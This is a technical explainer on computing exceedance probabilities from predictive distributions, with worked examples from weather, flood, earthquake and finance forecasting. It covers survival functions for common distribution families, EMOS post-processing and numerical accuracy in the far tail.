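# Exceedance probabilities from predictive distributions: how they are computed, checked and used

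## What is an exceedance probability, and how is it read off a predictive distribution?

An exceedance probability is the chance that an uncertain quantity ends up above a stated threshold, such as the chance that tomorrow's temperature passes 35°C or that a portfolio loses more than a million pounds by Friday. Weather services, flood engineers, seismologists and banks use exceedance probabilities because many of their decisions depend on whether a limit is passed. For example, a crane operator who must stop work above a certain wind speed cares more about the chance of passing that speed than about the most likely speed. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, give some typical warning limits: temperatures above 30°C, more than 30 mm of rain in an hour, and winds above 90 km/h.

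An exceedance probability comes from a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a future quantity Y. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) explain in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that such a forecast takes one of two forms. It can be a density, a curve for which the area underneath between any two values is the probability that Y lands between them, or a cumulative distribution function (CDF) F, where F(t) is the forecast probability that Y is at most t. The two forms carry the same information.

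To picture the exceedance probability, draw the density as a hill and put a vertical line through it at the threshold t. The whole hill has area 1. The area to the left of the line is F(t), and the area to the right is

S(t) = 1 − F(t) = P(Y > t).

Statisticians call S the survival function, a name from the study of lifetimes, where S(t) is the chance of living past age t. The exceedance probability is the survival function evaluated at the threshold.

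### One forecast, every threshold

Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's maximum temperature is normal with mean 31°C and standard deviation 2°C. The threshold of 35°C is then 4°C, or two standard deviations, above the mean. The probability that the maximum is at or below 35°C is 0.977, so the exceedance probability is S(35) = 1 − 0.977 = 0.023, or about 1 in 44.

Nothing in the calculation singles out 35. The same two parameters give the chance of passing any other temperature:

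| Threshold (°C) | Standard deviations above the mean | Chance of exceeding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | −1 | 0.841 |
| 31 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 33 | 1 | 0.159 |
| 35 | 2 | 0.023 |
| 37 | 3 | 0.0013 |
| 39 | 4 | 0.00003 |

The main convenience of forecasting a whole distribution is that one fitted distribution works for any threshold, as Baggio and Muzy note. A model trained only on whether Y passed 35 can't give the probability of passing 36. Forecast producers often publish the survival function as a table much like the one above. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, processes its forecasts with software called IMPROVER. *Probability Distribution*, a page of the software's documentation, includes an example file with the probability of passing each of 79 temperatures, starting at −60°C.

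Reading the curve in the other direction, from a probability to a value, gives a quantile. The p-quantile is the value that Y stays at or below with probability p, so the quantile function is the inverse of the CDF. In the temperature example, the 0.95 quantile, or 95th percentile, is 31 + 1.645 × 2 = 34.3°C, which is equivalent to a 5% chance of exceeding 34.3°C.

### Why a point forecast is not enough

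Now suppose the forecaster issues only the number 31. The chance of passing 35 could then be almost anything, because a point forecast doesn't include the spread of the distribution. If the forecast errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 degree, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. If the standard deviation is 4 degrees, it is about 1 in 6. *On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* (2011) describes a deterministic forecast as a single number and a probabilistic forecast as an entire function.

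A point forecast has no spread, so the analyst has to assume a distribution around it to get an exceedance probability. *Exceedance Probability Forecasting via Regression for Significant Wave Height Prediction* (2022) does this for ocean waves. A time-series model forecasts wave height, and a CDF converts that point forecast into the probability of passing a threshold. The approach is reasonable and gives operators both a point forecast and a probability from one model, but the probability depends on the assumed distribution as well as on the point forecast.

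The distribution also depends on what the forecaster knows. Tippett (2010), in *Constructing Probability Forecasts*, a set of lectures on seasonal prediction, uses summer temperatures in Trieste as an example. Over 1980–2009, the June–August average had a mean of 23.7°C and a standard deviation of 1.1°C. A normal distribution with those parameters gives a 12% chance that a summer averages above 25°C and about a one-in-three chance that it averages above 24.2°C. This is a climatological forecast, which uses the historical record but no information about the particular year. Tippett then shows two illustrative forecasts for a warm summer. The chance of exceeding 24.2°C is 48.7% in the forecast with modest skill and 73.1% in the one with high skill.

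So three forecasters can give probabilities of a third, a half and three quarters for the same place and threshold without any of them having made a mistake. An exceedance probability depends on the information the forecaster has, so there is no single "true" value that a user could look up. A better-informed forecaster will usually give a probability further from the climatological figure.

### "Above" and "at least"

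The survival function is strict: S(t) is the probability that Y is above t. A good deal of practice uses the non-strict version, the probability that Y is at least t. Baggio and Muzy, for instance, count an outcome exactly at the threshold as an exceedance. The two versions differ by the probability of landing exactly on the threshold:

P(Y ≥ t) = S(t) + P(Y = t).

The distinction between P(Y > t) and P(Y ≥ t) matters only when Y has a positive probability of equaling t exactly. For a continuous distribution such as the normal, that probability is zero.

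For counts, "at least" and "more than" give different probabilities. If the forecast for the number of storms in a season is a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with mean 3, the chance of at least 5 storms is 0.185, and the chance of more than 5 is 0.084. The two are easy to confuse when using software. For a count, *ccdf*, the survival-function routine in the Python library SciPy, starts its sum at the next whole number above the threshold, so a user who wants the chance of at least 5 storms has to ask for the value at 4.

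When a continuous quantity is rounded, reaching a threshold and exceeding it have different probabilities, as they do for a count. Suppose the weather station in the temperature example reports whole degrees. It reports at least 35 when the temperature is at least 34.5, which has probability 0.040. It reports more than 35, meaning 36 or more, when the temperature is at least 35.5, which has probability 0.012. The probability that the unrounded temperature exceeds 35 is 0.023, which lies between the two.

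Dan Hollis, a climatologist at the Met Office, had the same problem when labelling maps of rainy days. The maps showed the number of days with at least 0.2, 1.0 or 10.0 mm of rain, but the standard label for such data implied "greater than". Because British gauges record to 0.1 mm, Hollis could have declared thresholds of 0.1, 0.9 and 9.9 mm and got the same counts. He could also have written 0.19999 mm and so on, which avoids the assumption about precision, but he found neither solution elegant.

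Rainfall adds a second complication because it is often exactly zero. In *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast*, Hamill (2026) handles this with a neural network that outputs, for each point on a map of the United States, a probability of no rain and a continuous distribution for the positive amounts. If the probability of no rain is 0.7, the chance of more than 0 mm is 0.3, while the chance of at least 0 mm is 1. At any positive threshold, "more than" and "at least" give the same probability, because the distribution of positive amounts is continuous.

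The everyday "chance of rain" avoids the problem at zero by using a small positive threshold. The US National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines it as the probability of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a given point during a stated period. This is a non-strict exceedance probability. It does not indicate how hard the rain will fall, which would require probabilities for higher thresholds.

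It is safest to store the inequality with the probability. IMPROVER does this with a label that records whether the probability refers to values above or below the threshold, and whether the threshold itself counts. When IMPROVER converts a probability to its complement, it pairs "greater than" with "less than or equal to", so that an outcome exactly on the threshold is counted in only one of the two probabilities.

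### Return periods, and other names for the same thing

Flood engineers usually ask about the largest flow in a year, and they call the chance that it reaches a given value the annual exceedance probability. The US Geological Survey explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* describes the "100-year flood" as the one that a river has a 1% chance of equalling or exceeding in any year. More generally, the return level for T years is the value exceeded with probability 1/T in any year, and T is its return period.

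The "period" in "return period" is an average waiting time. If each year brings an exceedance with probability p, independently of other years, the chance that the first one arrives in year t is (1 − p)^(t−1) × p, since t − 1 years must pass without one. TU Delft's *Return Period* shows that the average wait is 1/p years. An engineer designing for a 25-year return period therefore needs the value with a yearly exceedance probability of 0.04, which is the 0.96 quantile of the yearly distribution. In general, the return level is the (1 − p) quantile, so it uses the same mathematics as the temperature example.

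Using a return period adds assumptions and some confusion. The derivation requires p to stay the same from year to year, but Calvani and Perona point out that many environmental processes have trends or shifts that break this condition. TU Delft's *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* handles this by letting the distribution's parameters change with time, so the level exceeded with probability p changes too.

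Even where the assumption holds, individual waits can differ widely from the average. On the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS found gaps of 4 to 28 years between successive "10-year floods" in a 98-year record. The agency now encourages people to say "1-percent annual exceedance probability flood", which is harder to misread.

Seismologists use a hazard curve, which plots the yearly rate of exceedance against the level of shaking at a site. USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?* starts with one possible earthquake and the distribution of shaking it would cause there. The share of that distribution above a chosen level is the probability of exceedance given that earthquake. Multiplying this probability by how often such an earthquake occurs gives a yearly rate, and adding the rates from all possible earthquakes gives one point on the curve. The analyst repeats this for 18 other levels of shaking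 and draws a smooth line through the points. Engineers use the curve to find the rate for a given level of shaking, or to find the shaking a building should withstand given a tolerable rate. When the rate is small, it is close to the yearly probability of exceedance.

Other fields have their own vocabulary for the same two readings:

| Field | Probability of passing a threshold | Threshold for a given probability |
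| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | probability of exceedance, chance of rain | percentile |
| Floods | annual exceedance probability | return level, flood quantile |
| Earthquakes | probability or annual rate of exceedance | probabilistic ground motion |
| Finance | tail probability | value at risk |
| Reliability engineering | reliability, survival probability | B10 life |

A bank's one-day 99% value at risk is the loss the bank has a 1% chance of exceeding tomorrow. The B10 life of a ball bearing is the age by which 10% of such bearings have failed, so 90% last longer.

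### Where the distribution comes from

Some forecasters describe the predictive distribution with a formula that has a few parameters, as in the temperature example. Others run a simulation many times from slightly different starting points. The simulated outcomes or paths form an ensemble, which represents a predictive distribution. The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to count the members above the threshold. In an example from the Met Office, 9 of 18 members are warmer than 5°C, so the chance of exceeding 5°C is 50%.

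Raw forecasts tend to have systematic errors, so most weather services apply post-processing, a statistical correction based on past forecasts and outcomes. The Met Office blends up to four forecasting models and calibrates the result before it publishes probabilities for 7,213 sites (as of April 2026).

Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A proper scoring rule measures forecast quality with a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true distribution.

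### Having a survival function and computing it

Every probability distribution has a CDF and therefore a survival function S(t), even if it has point masses, no density or no closed form. In practice, we may be unable to compute S(t), or able to compute it only approximately.

By default, SciPy uses a direct formula for the survival function if it has one. Otherwise, it computes the logarithm of the survival function and exponentiates it, or subtracts the CDF from 1. If it can do neither, it integrates the density numerically.

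Subtracting the CDF from 1 gives the exceedance probability by definition, but it loses accuracy far into the upper tail, where exceedance probabilities are most interesting. IMSL's *Usage Notes*, the manual of a numerical software library, gives an example four standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution, which is 39°C in the temperature forecast. The CDF there is 0.999968 to six decimal places, and subtracting it from 1 leaves 0.000032, which has only two significant digits. Because the normal curve is symmetric, evaluating the CDF four standard deviations below the mean gives the same probability more precisely, as 0.0000316713. At 41°C the CDF rounds to 1.000000 at six places, so the subtraction gives zero, although the forecast probability is about 3 in 10 million.

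## For which distribution families can the survival function be computed?

Forecasters can compute the survival function of nearly every distribution they use. Some families have an elementary formula, and some need a standard special function. Forecasters build others by truncating, mixing or transforming simpler distributions. A few have no convenient formula and may require numerical integration.

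*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) describes an R package that scores forecasts from more than twenty distribution families. Its appendix gives the CDF of each family, and many of the survival functions below are one minus those CDFs.

### Elementary formulas

An elementary formula uses only powers, exponentials and logarithms. In the table, μ is a location parameter, σ is a positive scale parameter, and z = (t − μ)/σ is the distance of the threshold t from μ in units of σ. The shape parameter ξ controls how slowly the upper tail decays.

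| Family | S(t) | Support | Typical uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | exp(−λt) | t ≥ 0 | waiting times between events |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/σ)^k) | t ≥ 0 | lifetimes of parts, wind speeds at a site |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + exp(z)) | all values | symmetric errors with tails heavier than the normal's |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/σ)^k) | t ≥ 0 | survival times, river flows |
| Pareto | (m/t)^α | t ≥ m | large insurance losses, incomes |
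| Gumbel | 1 − exp(−exp(−z)) | all values | yearly maxima |
| Generalised extreme value (GEV) | 1 − exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)) | 1 + ξz > 0 | yearly maxima of floods and gusts |
| Generalised Pareto | (1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ) | z ≥ 0 and 1 + ξz > 0 | amounts by which values pass a high threshold |

If wind speed at a site follows a Weibull distribution with scale 8 m/s and shape 2, the probability that it exceeds 16 m/s is exp(−2²), or 0.018.

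At ξ = 0 the last two formulas divide by zero, so their limits are used instead: the GEV becomes the Gumbel and the generalised Pareto becomes the exponential. When ξ is negative, both families have a highest possible value at μ − σ/ξ. For example, a GEV with μ = 20, σ = 5 and ξ = −0.2 stops at 45, so the forecast probability of exceeding 46 is exactly zero. The zero comes from the fitted shape, not from rounding, and users should consider carefully whether to believe it. Theory supports both families as models of extremes, but how far to trust an assumed tail is a separate question.

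### Standard special functions

The normal density has no elementary integral. Mathematicians gave the integral a name instead, and numerical libraries compute it about as readily as a logarithm. Three such functions cover most of the remaining textbook families:

- The complementary error function, erfc(x), is 2/√π times the integral of exp(−u²) from x to infinity.
- The regularised incomplete gamma function P(a, x) is the chance that a gamma variable with shape a and scale 1 is at most x. Its complement is Q(a, x) = 1 − P(a, x).
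- The regularised incomplete beta function I(x; a, b) is the chance that a beta variable with parameters a and b is at most x.

| Family | S(t) | Support | Typical uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | ½ erfc(z/√2) | all values | temperature, forecast errors |
| Log-normal | ½ erfc((log t − μ)/(σ√2)) | t > 0 | river flows, wind speed, asset prices |
| Gamma, shape α, rate β | Q(α, βt) | t ≥ 0 | rain amounts, insurance claims |
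| Beta | I(1 − t; b, a) | 0 to 1 | proportions, such as cloud cover |
| Student t, ν degrees of freedom | ½ I(ν/(ν + z²); ν/2, ½) for z ≥ 0 | all values | financial returns, small samples |
| Poisson, mean λ | P(t + 1, λ) | 0, 1, 2, … | counts of storms or accidents |
| Binomial, n trials | I(p; t + 1, n − t) | 0 to n | number of successes |
| Negative binomial | I(1 − p; t + 1, n) | 0, 1, 2, … | counts more variable than the Poisson |

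For the three count families, t is a whole number and S(t) is the chance of more than t events.

The survival function of a Poisson count is a gamma integral because the count can be expressed in terms of waiting times. More than four storms hit in a season if and only if the fifth storm arrives before the season ends, and in a Poisson process the waiting time to the fifth storm has a gamma distribution. With a mean of 3 storms, P(5, 3) = 0.185, which matches the figure for "at least 5 storms" in the earlier example.

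The binomial works similarly. We can simulate n trials by drawing n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and counting those below p. More than t of them fall below p exactly when the (t + 1)th smallest does. The (t + 1)th smallest has a beta distribution, so the binomial survival function at t equals that beta distribution's cumulative distribution function at p.

In practice, a single library call computes the survival function, and mistakes are more likely in the parameters. USGS publishes a Python function that passes its inputs to SciPy's survival routine for four families. Its documentation gives an example in which a log-normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25 exceeds 1.5 with probability 0.41. But SciPy's log-normal routine takes a shape and then a shift, so the example actually uses a log-normal whose logarithm has standard deviation 1, shifted up by 0.25. For a log-normal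 with the stated mean and standard deviation, the probability is 0.04. Checking the output against a known value, such as the median, catches this kind of error.

### Distributions built from simpler ones

Many useful forecast distributions are modified versions of these families, and their survival functions can usually be derived in a line or two. Here S₀ and F₀ are the survival function and CDF of the unmodified distribution.

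| Construction | S(t) | Support | Typical uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated below at a | S₀(t) / S₀(a) | t > a | wind speed |
| Censored below at a | S₀(t) | t ≥ a, with probability F₀(a) exactly at a | rain |
| Zero-inflated, with chance p₀ of zero | (1 − p₀) S₊(t), where S₊ describes the positive amounts | t ≥ 0 | rain, insurance claims |
| Mixture with weights w₁, w₂, … | w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t) + … | wherever any component has probability | combined forecasts |
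| Spliced at u | S₀(t) up to u, then S₀(u) × S_tail(t) | body below u, tail above | losses, river flows |
| Increasing transformation Y = g(Z) | S_Z(g⁻¹(t)) | range of g | log-normal, normalising flows |

Truncation discards every outcome at or below a and rescales the rest, so S(t) becomes the probability that Y exceeds t given that it exceeds a. For t ≥ a, this is S₀(t)/S₀(a), because any outcome above t is also above a. Censoring keeps every outcome but records those below a as a. This doesn't affect outcomes above t, so S(t) = S₀(t).

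Suppose a normal distribution has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the quantity can't be negative. The normal puts 0.159 of its probability below zero. Censoring moves all of that to exactly zero and leaves the chance of exceeding 5 at 0.067. Truncation spreads it over the positive values in proportion to their density, which raises the chance of exceeding 5 to 0.067/0.841 = 0.079. The chance of exceeding any other positive threshold also rises by 19%. Truncation raises the mean to about 2.6, although the location parameter is still 2. Truncation suits wind, which is seldom exactly zero, and censoring suits rain, which often is. Parameters fitted for one version give wrong probabilities in the other.

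Jordan and colleagues implement a general form in which the user sets the probability at each limit. With only a lower limit at zero, and probability L there, it reduces to

S(t) = (1 − L) × S₀(t) / S₀(0).

Setting L, the probability of a dry day, to 0 gives truncation, and setting it to F₀(0) gives censoring. Any other L gives a zero-inflated distribution, in which the probability of a dry day does not depend on the distribution of wet-day amounts. If 70% of days are dry and the amounts on wet days are exponential with mean 4 mm, the probability of more than 10 mm is 0.3 × exp(−2.5), or 0.025.

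By the law of total probability, the survival function of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' survival functions. A component with a small weight can still contribute most of the tail probability. For example, if the earlier temperature forecast, with mean 31°C and standard deviation 2°C, has weight 0.9 and a less certain forecast, with mean 33°C and standard deviation 4°C, has weight 0.1, the chance of exceeding 39°C is 0.0067, and the second component contributes more than 99% of it. A single normal distribution that used the weighted averages of the means and standard deviations would miss nearly all of that probability.

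*Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (Lakatos, 2026) mixes two normal temperature forecasts in this way, one from a classical statistical method and one from a neural network. Letting the weight differ between low, medium and high stations improved the forecasts slightly but significantly at stations with no training data.

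A spliced distribution uses one family for values up to a join point u and another above it. For a threshold t above u, the probability that Y exceeds t is the probability that it exceeds u, multiplied by the probability that it exceeds t given that it exceeds u. If the probability of exceeding u is 0.05, and the excess above u is generalised Pareto with scale 10 and shape 0.2, the probability of exceeding u + 20 is 0.05 × 1.4^(−5), or about 0.009. The two-piece normal, which economists use for inflation forecasts with lopsided risks, similarly joins two half-normals of different widths at the peak.

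### Transformations and normalising flows

If Y = g(Z) and g always increases, Y exceeds t exactly when Z exceeds g⁻¹(t). Suppose the natural logarithm of a river's flow is normal with standard deviation 0.5, and the median flow is 100 m³/s. On the log scale, a flow of 250 m³/s is log(2.5)/0.5 = 1.83 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of exceeding it is 0.033. Unlike a density, the survival function needs no correction for the stretching of the axis. If g always decreases and Z is continuous, the inequality flips and the exceedance probability is F_Z(g⁻¹(t)), where F_Z is the cumulative distribution function of Z.

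Normalising flows are machine-learning models that pass a simple variable, usually a standard normal, through a learned invertible function g. In one dimension, a continuous invertible function must always increase or always decrease, so a one-dimensional flow is a monotone transformation, like the one that defines the log-normal, however many layers it has. Its survival function can be computed exactly once g⁻¹(t) is available. Some flows provide this inverse directly. For the others, a root-finder can solve g(z) = t for z, which is easy because g is monotone. If a flow models many variables jointly, however, computing the probability for one variable generally requires integrating over the others or simulating.

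### Families with no convenient formula

Tweedie distributions of the compound Poisson-gamma type are the mildest case. Imagine that a day has a Poisson number of showers, with mean λ, and that each shower brings a gamma amount of rain with shape α and rate β. The total from n showers is gamma with shape nα, so averaging over n gives

S(t) = sum over n ≥ 1 of exp(−λ) λⁿ/n! × Q(nα, βt).

The sum has no closed form, but it converges quickly, and cancellation causes no loss of precision because every term is positive. With an average of one shower a day and exponential amounts with mean 5 mm, the first five terms give a probability of 0.182 for more than 10 mm in a day, and the later terms add only 0.0006.

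Sums of log-normals come up whenever someone adds quantities that each vary by percentages, such as the values of the assets in a portfolio. For two independent log-normals X and Y, either X passes t alone, or X takes some smaller value x and Y has to make up the difference:

S(t) = S_X(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f_X(x) S_Y(t − x) dx.

A standard integration routine can compute the survival function of a sum of two independent log-normal variables. With a dozen terms, the integral has to be repeated on a grid, and many analysts simulate instead or replace the sum with a single log-normal that has the same mean and variance. The replacement is quick but may still be inaccurate in the tail.

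Stable laws, which arise as limits of sums of heavy-tailed shocks, are more awkward. The normal, the Cauchy and the Lévy distributions are stable laws with familiar formulas, but most others have no simple formula even for the density. What they do have is a simple characteristic function φ(u), the average value of exp(iuY), which determines the distribution completely. For a continuous distribution, an inversion formula recovers the survival function:

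S(t) = ½ + (1/π) ∫₀^∞ Im[exp(−iut) φ(u)] / u du,

where Im means the imaginary part. The integrand oscillates, and a large t makes it oscillate faster. A small S(t) also has to emerge from ½ plus an integral close to −½. Getting a probability of 10⁻¹² to two digits therefore means computing the integral to about 14 decimal places. Far out, a series for the tail is better. For a symmetric stable law with index 1.5 and scale 1, S(t) is close to 0.2 × t^(−1.5), which gives about 0.0002 at t = 100.

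Other transforms have similar limits. *Technique for computing the PDFs and CDFs* (2010) approximates the distributions of a class of non-negative variables using successive derivatives of the Laplace transform, the average of exp(−sY). Higher-order approximations are more accurate in theory, but in ordinary computer arithmetic the calculation often breaks down when the order goes much beyond 100.

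Methods developed for a specific family can make its survival function much easier to compute. The generalised chi-square, a weighted sum of squared normal variables, has no simple formula in general. *New methods to compute the generalized chi-square distribution* (2024) gives tail approximations that return the logarithm of the probability and reach values as small as 10 to the power −10³⁰⁸.

### Where the parameters come from: EMOS

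None of these formulas gives a forecast until it has parameters. In weather forecasting they often come from ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a post-processing method that regresses the parameters of a chosen family on summary statistics of an ensemble. Lakatos uses a typical version for forecasts in Germany two days ahead, based on a 50-member ensemble from the European weather centre ECMWF. Temperature gets a normal distribution with

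μ = a + b² × ensemble mean,

σ = c² + d² × ensemble standard deviation.

The coefficient a removes a constant bias, and c² and d² correct the spread. The squares stop σ from becoming negative. The fitting routine chooses the four coefficients to minimise the average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over recent forecasts and outcomes. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule for whole distributions.

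Suppose the ensemble has a mean of 30°C and a standard deviation of 1.2°C, and the fitted coefficients are a = 1, b² = 1, c² = 0.5 and d² = 1.25. Then μ is 31 and σ is 2, which is the temperature forecast used throughout, and the chance of exceeding 35°C is 1 in 44. A normal distribution with the uncorrected ensemble mean and standard deviation would give a chance of about 1 in 65,000.

The link equations vary. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, regress the variance on the ensemble variance. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) makes the logarithm of the scale linear in the ensemble standard deviation, which keeps the scale positive.

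Studies also differ in the data they use to fit the coefficients. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) fits one set of coefficients to a whole region, using the previous 30 days for temperature and 35 for wind, whereas Asch and colleagues fit each grid point separately. Pooling data across a region gives steadier estimates but can hide local features such as a cold valley. A compromise is to group similar stations and fit one set of coefficients to each group.

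Temperature almost always gets a normal distribution. Wind speed can't be negative and is skewed to the right, so the usual choice is a normal truncated at zero. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) lists log-normal, GEV and truncated GEV distributions as alternatives. An ordinary GEV can put some probability on negative speeds, which truncation removes. For gusts, *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) uses a logistic truncated at zero, and the truncation rule gives its survival function in elementary form:

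S(t) = (1 + exp(−μ/σ)) / (1 + exp((t − μ)/σ)).

One distribution family may not fit both low and high wind speeds. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) describes two alternatives. A regime-switching forecast uses the truncated normal when the weather model predicts wind below a switching speed, and a heavier-tailed family such as the GEV otherwise. A mixture combines both families, with a weight that depends on the predicted wind speed. The mixture avoids a jump in the exceedance probability when the prediction crosses the switching speed.

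A predictive distribution for rainfall needs a positive probability of exactly zero. Asch and colleagues use a GEV censored at zero. If G is the CDF of the uncensored GEV, the probability of no rain is G(0) and the probability of exceeding any t ≥ 0 is 1 − G(t). They regress the mean of the uncensored GEV on the ensemble mean and the share of members with no rain. The scale depends on the average difference between pairs of members. Another common choice, from Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill in 2015, is a gamma distribution shifted left and censored at zero.

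A neural network can replace the regression without changing these formulas. Lakatos trains three kinds of network, all of which output the location and scale of a normal or truncated normal, so the exceedance probability is computed from these parameters as in EMOS.

### Why 1 − F(t) can return zero

The rounding error in 1 − F(t) seen at six decimal places also occurs in double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, but further into the tail. The chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 10 is about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, but subtracting the computed CDF from 1 gives 0.

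This happens because double-precision numbers are unevenly spaced. They keep about 16 significant digits. Near zero they can be as small as around 10⁻³⁰⁸ at full precision, but just below 1 neighbouring numbers are 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The CDF at 10 differs from 1 by far less than that, so it rounds to exactly 1 before the subtraction, which is itself exact.

Subtracting the CDF from one loses accuracy in the upper tail before it fails completely. For a normal distribution, the true exceedance probability at eight standard deviations above the mean is 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but subtracting the closest floating-point number to the CDF gives 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, an error of 7%. *Random Variate Generation with Formal Guarantees* (2025) measured the range of the normal distribution routines in the GNU Scientific Library, a widely used numerical package. The CDF can distinguish values up to 8.29 standard deviations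 above the mean, and the survival function can do so up to 37.52. In the lower tail the CDF has the longer range, so the paper uses the CDF below the median and the survival function above it.

The loss also occurs at less extreme thresholds. In single precision, the 32-bit format common in machine learning, the CDF of an exponential distribution with mean 1 rounds to 1 at a threshold of 17.33, so subtracting it from 1 gives zero. The survival function, computed directly, doesn't round to zero until 103.97. A threshold of 20 has an exceedance probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, which may well matter to an engineer assessing a dangerous failure.

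Dedicated survival routines avoid the subtraction. For the normal, they call erfc directly or use its behaviour at large z:

S(z) ≈ φ(z)/z × (1 − 1/z² + 3/z⁴ − 15/z⁶),

where φ is now the standard normal density. At z = 10 this gives 7.62 × 10⁻²⁴, correct to all three digits. The series is less useful near the centre, so software switches methods at some point. *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (2025) uses an approximation of this kind, with a switch at z = 19, and measures its accuracy against high-precision reference values.

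An elementary formula can still lose accuracy numerically. The Gumbel survival function, 1 − exp(−exp(−z)), contains the same subtraction. At z = 40 the inner exponential is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, the outer one rounds to 1, and the result is 0. The function expm1, found in numerical libraries, computes exp(x) − 1 accurately for small x, so −expm1(−exp(−z)) gives the right answer. Its companion, log1p, does the same for log(1 + x). *Stabilizing the Kumaraswamy Distribution* (2024) addresses the same kind of cancellation in a closed-form family on the interval from 0 to 1.

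### Log-survival functions

Far enough into the tail, S(t) is too small to store as an ordinary floating-point number. At 40 standard deviations above the mean, the normal survival function is about 4 × 10⁻³⁵⁰, which underflows to 0 even if the routine is exact. Its logarithm, −804.6, is easy to store. SciPy's documentation for *logccdf*, its log-survival routine, recommends working with logarithms for this reason.

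Tiny probabilities can arise inside calculations with ordinary answers. Few decisions depend directly on a probability of 10⁻³⁵⁰, and the assumed shape of the tail will be wrong long before that point, but a fitting routine may well evaluate a normal with location −9 and scale 1, truncated below at zero. The chance of exceeding 1 is then S₀(1)/S₀(0), which is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ divided by 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, or about 0.00007. Computing each survival value as 1 minus the CDF gives 0/0, while subtracting the log-survival values and exponentiating gives the right answer. *Random Variate Generation with Formal Guarantees* also collects bug reports against numerical libraries, including several about SciPy's truncated normals in the far tail.

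Fitting also needs log-survival values when some outcomes are known only to exceed a limit, such as the survival times of patients still alive at the end of a study. Each of these outcomes adds log S(t) to the log-likelihood, so if a single S(t) underflows to zero, the total becomes negative infinity. *Gaussian process regression for survival data with competing risks* (2013) avoids this by switching to the large-z series for erfc. The paper's printed formula is worth checking before use, because it has coefficients of 2 and 8 where the standard series has 3 and 15.

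The log-survival value can be computed from an accurate log-CDF. At z = 10 the log-CDF is −7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, which double precision can store because the number is near 0 rather than near 1. If a is minus the log-CDF, the log-survival value is log(1 − exp(−a)). *Estimators for Archimedean copulas in high dimensions* (2012) describes a function that computes this accurately by using expm1 when a is below log 2 and log1p when it is above. The method fails if the library computed its log-CDF by taking the logarithm of an ordinary CDF, because far in the upper tail the CDF rounds to 1 and its logarithm is 0.

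### When the library has no routine for the family

A library may offer a survival function for a family without having a separate formula for it. Botvinnik (2015), in *Survival vs 1-cdf clarification*, asked SciPy's mailing list what the SciPy documentation meant by "sometimes more accurate". The reply was that the survival function is more accurate in the right tail, but that for families without an explicit implementation it was computed as 1 minus the CDF, which has low accuracy far into the tail. A user who calls the survival function may therefore still get the cancellation error.

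The distribution classes that SciPy added in version 1.15 have the longer list of fallbacks described earlier. They also let the user choose the method and raise an error if it isn't available for that family, so a user can find out whether a direct formula exists by requesting it. With other software, the user can test the routine by moving the threshold further into the upper tail. If the results fall in steps of about 10⁻¹⁶ and then become exactly zero, the routine is subtracting the cumulative probability from one.

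If a distribution has no survival function routine, the function can usually be computed another way. The symmetry trick for the normal works for any distribution symmetric about μ, with the CDF evaluated at 2μ − t. For a log-normal or a flow, the survival function can be computed from that of the underlying variable. For a mixture, it is the weighted sum of the components' survival functions, which can be combined as logarithms if they are very small. For almost any other distribution, the density can be integrated from t upwards. This adds only positive numbers, but the integration has to start at t with a step suited to the tail, because a routine that spreads its points over a huge range can miss the small region that holds nearly all the probability.

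## What if the forecast is only a set of samples or quantiles?

Many forecasts come without a formula for the distribution. A weather centre may publish 50 simulated temperatures, and a machine-learning model may output nine quantiles for each hour. Either format gives exceedance probabilities down to a certain size. To estimate smaller probabilities, the user has to assume something about the tail.

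### Counting members above the threshold

If k of an ensemble's M members are above the threshold, the counting estimate of the exceedance probability is k/M. To see how accurate it is, suppose the members are independent draws from the predictive distribution, and let p be the probability that this distribution gives to exceeding t. Each member is above t with probability p, so k has a binomial distribution with mean Mp and variance Mp(1 − p). Dividing by M shows that k/M is right on average, with

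standard error = √(p(1 − p)/M).

In the Met Office example, 9 of 18 members were above 5°C, which gives an estimated probability of 50% with a standard error of about 0.12. A different set of 18 members could easily have given 40% or 60%.

Small probabilities are harder to estimate from samples. With 50 members, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.02. If the true probability is 0.02, the standard error is also about 0.02. There is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that no member exceeds the threshold and a 37% chance that exactly one does. There is a 26% chance that two or more do, which makes the estimate at least double the true probability.

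For rare events, the relative error is about 1/√(Mp), where Mp is the expected number of members above the threshold. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 such members, so the ensemble needs about 5,000 members for a probability of 0.02 and about 100,000 for a probability of 0.001.

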